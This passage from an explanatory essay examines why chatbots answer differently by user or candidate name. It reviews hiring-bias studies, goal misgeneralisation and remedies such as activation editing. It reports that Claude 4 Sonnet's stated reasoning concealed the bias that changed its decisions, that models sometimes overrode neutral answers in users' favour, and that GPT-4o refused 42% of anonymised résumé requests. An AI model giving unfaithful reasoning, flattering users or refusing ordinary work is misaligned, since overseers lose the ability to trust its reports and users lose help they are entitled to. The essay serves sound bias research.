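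Ambiguous requests are another reason to adapt answers to the presumed user. ChatGPT has to choose a meaning for "ece", and if most people called Ashley who use the abbreviation mean early childhood education, that choice will be right more often than a random one.

These arguments support tailoring answers to users' stated preferences more strongly than tailoring them to names. In the invented example of simple and technical explanations, matching the explanation to the user's gender would satisfy 55% of people, compared with 50% if everyone got the same one. But 45% of women would get the explanation they like less because they are women. A chatbot could do far better by asking how technical the explanation should be, or by noticing how the user writes about the subject. It could also ask what a user means by "ece".

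*Alignment by Stereotyping* offers some support for this alternative. Models relied less on group prototypes when the demographic information was spread across a conversation, and the study recommends that chatbots with memory build up a person's own history instead of demographic labels. A history can also mislead a chatbot, as the effect of chat topics on salary suggestions showed, but it is at least about the person asking.

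How much an assumption matters also depends on the request. If María doesn't want a Mexican dish, she can ask for something else, but a neighbourhood left off a list is as hard to notice as a lowered salary figure. Pawar and colleagues and Kantharuban and colleagues both want chatbots to disclose when they have made an assumption about the user. This would help with recipe requests and much more with housing advice, but the false denials suggest that companies can't get such disclosures just by having the chatbot explain itself.

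### A simpler answer for Ashley

Suppose Ashley, an experienced engineer, asks ChatGPT why her database query is slow and gets a simpler explanation than Anthony does, though she would have preferred his. Research on how trained systems fail in unfamiliar situations offers two descriptions of what may have gone wrong.

*Capability misgeneralisation* means that a system has the right aim but carries it out badly in new cases. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that it competently pursues a wrong aim, which training did not rule out because it produced the same good results there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the second failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the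 end, often ignoring the coin. If it had headed for the coin but fallen into a pit, that would have been a capability failure.

Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the designers reward exactly the right thing. In one of their examples, a language model saw a few worked sums in which it first had to ask for the value of an unknown. When a sum contained no unknowns, the model still asked an unnecessary question.

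In Ashley's case, the right aim is to give each user the explanation that helps them most. Under capability misgeneralisation, ChatGPT has that aim but misjudges her expertise. Its training data may have included few experts called Ashley, so it treats the name as a sign of inexperience. Once she mentions her ten years as a database administrator, the explanation should become technical.

If the cause is goal misgeneralisation, ChatGPT has learned to give each user the kind of answer that people in her group usually like. For typical users, this aim and the right one produce the same answers and ratings, so training doesn't favour one over the other. For Ashley, who is not typical, ChatGPT correctly infers that she is a woman and estimates what women on average prefer, then writes an excellent simple explanation that she doesn't want. Her ten years of experience may change the answer little,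 and a model that was better at inferring gender would serve her worse.

Researchers could look for the difference by adding increasing evidence of expertise to the request and checking whether the gap between the names disappears. None of the studies described here did this, and the result might not be decisive. The gap could remain because a model with the right aim overlooked the evidence, or disappear because a model with the wrong aim treated database administrators as another group to match.

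Ashley's simpler answer might also fit neither description. If the reward model scored simple explanations higher under women's names, as in the invented example, then ChatGPT learned what its training rewarded, and the mistake is in the reward. If the name only makes simpler words slightly more likely, as in the association account, the model may have no aim concerning Ashley. OpenAI's 53% figure for simpler explanations fits all these possibilities.

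## What reduces the differences, and what that shows about the cause

Testing what reduces a name-based gap can also help show its cause. If a chatbot gives Ashley a simpler explanation because it is tailoring the answer to her, telling it to give her the same answer as everyone else should close most of the gap. If the cause is only a learned association, that instruction should help less, and adding detail about her problem should help instead, as stating the value did for used bicycles.

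The best-studied remedies are for hiring and similar decisions, where the name belongs to a subject, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

### Removing the name

Under both explanations, removing the name should close the gap if nothing else in the request reveals the group. If the gap does close, that confirms that the name carried the information, but it doesn't show why the model used it.

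Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When software replaced every name with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared in the four models they could still test. This result was guaranteed, because without the names the two versions of each prompt were identical and any remaining difference had to be noise. They nevertheless call it the "clearest evidence to date" about how the bias operates.

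The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests with placeholders, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer who anonymised applications this way could get no evaluation for many of them.

Real résumés contain cues other than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men or women. Models asked to guess the candidate's group were nearly always right. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender.

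Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men did best, and those with Indian or Malay details tended to do worst. When each résumé competed with a version that had no such details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. The researchers chose stereotyped details, and some of these could matter for a job, such as membership of a robotics club. But in another test, on four models, the résumés differed only in the candidates' languages, none of which any job required. The Chinese version still won most often with all four models.

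These preferences contrast with the recent results for names, where models have mostly favoured women and, in some tests, Black candidates. Perhaps post-training corrects bias against groups that Americans widely recognise as disadvantaged but leaves other associations unchanged. The studies also differ in country, groups and models, so this is only a guess.

### Telling the model to ignore the group

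Telling a model not to discriminate once looked like an easy fix. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested such instructions on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year. A language model wrote scenarios in which someone must decide about a person, such as whether to offer a job, approve a loan or grant parole. The researchers kept 70 in which "yes" was clearly the favourable answer. They then varied the person's age, gender and race, either stating the gender and race or implying them with a name.

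They measured each group's advantage as a difference in log odds:

**score = ln(odds of "yes" for the group) − ln(odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old white man)**

A score of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced stated identities, the advantages for non-white and non-binary people were smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

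The researchers then added a short statement to the end of each prompt. Two statements worked especially well. One said that the law prohibited considering protected characteristics. The other said that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, and asked Claude to decide as if they had been redacted. With these statements, the average score fell to about 0.15, which moves a 50% chance to only 54%. The answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so Claude had not just started saying "yes" to everyone.

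Taken alone, this looks like behaviour that a model can stop on request, as one would expect of tailoring. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, for other reasons. They speculated that the people who rated Claude's answers may have had different views from the typical American voter, or that Claude may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

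#### Realistic hiring prompts

Instructions against bias were no longer enough when the prompts were more like real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks put names suggesting Black or white men or women on real résumés for IT jobs and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four such instructions. In the simple version, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The realistic version added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

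GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same situation. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller.

The models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one selective version, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black candidates than for white ones, and for women than for men. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning. For example, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams on the grounds that her long technical career in the military outweighed her résumé's poor formatting. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds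 of the formatting and the military career.

All of these prompts already forbade discrimination, so the figures show how much of a gap remained, not how much the instructions had removed. The instructions could also have contributed to the gap by drawing attention to race and gender. In their Japanese test, Hoffstedde and colleagues compared results with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was 0.16 points without the instruction and 0.14 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* also reports that two prompt-based remedies were ineffective.

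The position of the instruction doesn't seem to explain these failures. Karvonen and Marks placed it before the résumé, while Hoffstedde and colleagues placed it after, as Tamkin and colleagues had done with their short profiles. The longer prompts and newer models are more likely reasons.

#### Why a smaller gap can mislead

A model whose gap shrinks after an instruction may still be influenced by the group. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) adapted 65 of the 2023 scenarios so that each also had a version that didn't mention race or gender. The study could then compare a model's answer about, say, a Black woman with its answer to that version.

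The instructions partly reduced the average gaps between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers, which the model gave without seeing race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the blind answers, in log odds, was 3.85 with no instruction. It rose to 4.64 with an instruction to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when the model was asked what it would have answered without knowing them. Log odds exaggerate changes near certainty: a move from 99% to 99.99% counts as 4.6 but would rarely alter a decision. Even so, an effective instruction should have reduced the distance. The 0.92 correlation from 2023 could not have shown this problem, because it compared the new answers with the original biased ones.

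A model told to ignore someone's gender still has that information. It seems to work out a new answer that fits the instruction, and it may predict poorly what it would have said without the information, so the change in its answers is weak evidence about what caused the original difference. The difference can shrink because the model overcompensates for an association, or persist because the model fails to stop tailoring its answers.

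Christian and Mazor had more success when they let a model consult a fresh copy of itself that had received the request without race or gender. This works for the same reason as removing the name, but it also offers a way to detect deliberate tailoring. If a model has seen the neutral answer and still gives a different one, an unnoticed association is a less convincing explanation. In a separate test where users had revealed their opinions, models sometimes overrode the neutral answer in the user's favour. Repeating that test with users' names would help show whether name-based differences are deliberate.

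### Editing the group out of the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the group from the model's internal numbers. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point. If the points for Black and white names tend to differ in a consistent direction, researchers can move every point to the middle along that direction. The method has four steps:

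1. Run the model on short scenarios about people from the two groups, and average the numbers at each layer to get one point per group, *r₁* and *r₂*.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the group direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b* = ½(*r₁* · *u* + *r₂* · *u*).
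4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each point *v* with a corrected one:

**v′ = v − (v · u − b)u**

They repeated this for race and gender at every token and every layer. As an invented example, suppose the average position along the race direction is 3 for white names and 1 for Black names, so the midpoint is 2. Points at 3.4 and 0.8 would both move to 2. The move doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to that direction, which ideally includes the candidate's years of experience.

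In the four open models, moving points to the midpoint usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5, on prompts where instructions had failed. Deleting the group component instead left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

#### What the edit shows about the cause

The most informative result comes from résumés without names. The researchers added membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or of Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of that preference, even though its directions came from scenarios about named people.

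Names and colleges therefore seem to affect these decisions partly through a shared representation of race. If each name were linked directly to particular jobs, an edit based on names would be unlikely to work on colleges too. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but prestige is a less likely explanation because editing the representation of race worked.

The edit can't show how the model came to prefer one group, because it removes the group information whether the preference came from the original text or from post-training. Tailoring also requires the model to represent the group, so the edit would probably reduce tailoring too.

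*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes the reverse experiment for credit decisions, which adds a group difference to the model's internal numbers at various strengths and counts how many decisions flip. If shifting the numbers towards one group flips more decisions than shifting them towards the other, the model doesn't treat the groups symmetrically, even if its ordinary decisions look fair.

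#### What the edit costs

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by only 0.1 percentage points and Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5. Gemma 3 27B's score fell by 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. The change was at most 1.8 points on simple prompts, but on realistic ones Gemma 3 12B went from accepting 53.5% of candidates to 67.0%, while Mistral Small went from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of Gemma's rise. If one group has a 12-point advantage, it is only 6 points above the average, so treating everybody like that group would raise acceptance by only that much. Adding a gender gap of the same size would bring the rise to 12 points, which is still less than the actual 13.5, so the edit seems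 to have made the model more lenient as well as fairer.

This method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer could use it on an open model but not on ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. According to the same paper, earlier researchers who erased race information from two small models removed only about half the bias, and their edit generalised poorly to other prompts.

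### A test that could separate the explanations

None of these remedies isolates the effect of tailoring answers to the user, because the name never belonged to the person asking. A better test would use the same name twice, once for the user and once for someone the user asks about.

In one version of the slow database query example, the user is called Ashley or Anthony. In the other, an unnamed user says that a colleague called Ashley or Anthony wrote the query. The explanation is for the user in both versions, so there is no reason to fit it to the colleague. The researchers would then add an instruction either to adapt the answer to the user or to give the answer anyone would get. Finally, they would run every version on the same model before post-training, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after reinforcement learning.

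| Comparison | Learned association alone | User tailoring as well |
|---|---|---|
| User name and subject name | Similar gaps | Larger gap for the user name |
| Tailoring invited and forbidden | Little difference | Larger gap when invited, mainly for the user name |
| Before and after post-training | Gap stays the same or shrinks | Gap for the user name grows |

No single row would settle the question. For example, a larger gap for user names could arise just because the user's name is more prominent in the prompt. But if all three comparisons pointed to tailoring, association alone would be a poor explanation.

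The second row works properly only at the later stages, because a model doesn't reliably follow instructions before post-training. Detecting small gaps also takes many answers. Researchers would need about 4,400 pairs for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing OpenAI's 53% figure for simpler explanations from 50% in another version. Outsiders could afford this, though usually only for finished models.

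### When the model may be tailoring to the employer

Hiring needs a further test because the user is the employer. A chatbot that ranks women higher may be tailoring its rankings to recruiters' presumed preferences. A gap in rankings between candidates with different names therefore rules out tailoring to the candidate, but not tailoring to the employer.

Three results count against the simplest version of this idea, that the model fits its choice to the particular employer. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the preference for Black and female candidates, but when they deleted that language, the preference remained about as strong. It also appeared when they used a description of Palantir's culture and a job in Texas. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier added coded hints to their scenarios, such as a wish for a "clean-cut all-American type", and Claude's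 pattern of preferences stayed largely the same. In the Japanese study, women's names scored 0.14 points higher even on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold about 11% of management jobs there.

The three tests don't rule out the possibility that a model assumes all employers want to avoid any appearance of discrimination against women and minorities. But two of the four instructions that Karvonen and Marks used explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. A model that was trying to do what the employer wanted should have followed those instructions, unless it didn't detect that it was favouring anyone.

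Researchers could test this more directly by changing what the employer says about itself. One version might mention complaints that the company hires too few women, and another that it hires too few men. If the gap shifted toward the group named in the complaint, the model would be tailoring its responses to the employer. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would more likely be a general preference.

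### Which parts of the test exist

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing training stages for subjects. They compared models before and after post-training, using ten matched pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The models chose between two résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, so the study tested the effect of stated identity, not of names.

Post-training multiplied the advantages of women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disabled candidates by about two and a half. The effects on choices are modest. By the paper's estimates, a woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 50.6% of the time before post-training and about 53.2% of the time afterwards.

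The fivefold increase also overstates how far post-training shifted the models towards considering gender. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications, and their choices were close to random. Post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the weight of being a woman therefore grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the weight of being disabled fell. Much of the change may have come from the models answering less randomly, which would make an existing preference more visible. The fivefold increase is therefore weaker evidence that the preference originated in post-training than it first appears.

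The training data offer some support for a post-training correction. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could examine the part that concerns safety. Examples that advocated equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. Post-training raised the chances of women and Black candidates and lowered those of disabled candidates, as one would expect if such examples produce the preference. With only three groups to compare, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

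For user names, OpenAI's comparison of training stages covers harmful stereotypes but not harmless tailoring. OpenAI's custom instructions included a warning that discouraged tailoring, while Neumann and colleagues used system prompts that invited it. Neither study varied the instruction while keeping everything else the same.

None of the studies described here put the same name in both positions of an otherwise identical request. That comparison doesn't require access to unfinished models, so any researcher with an ordinary account could run it.
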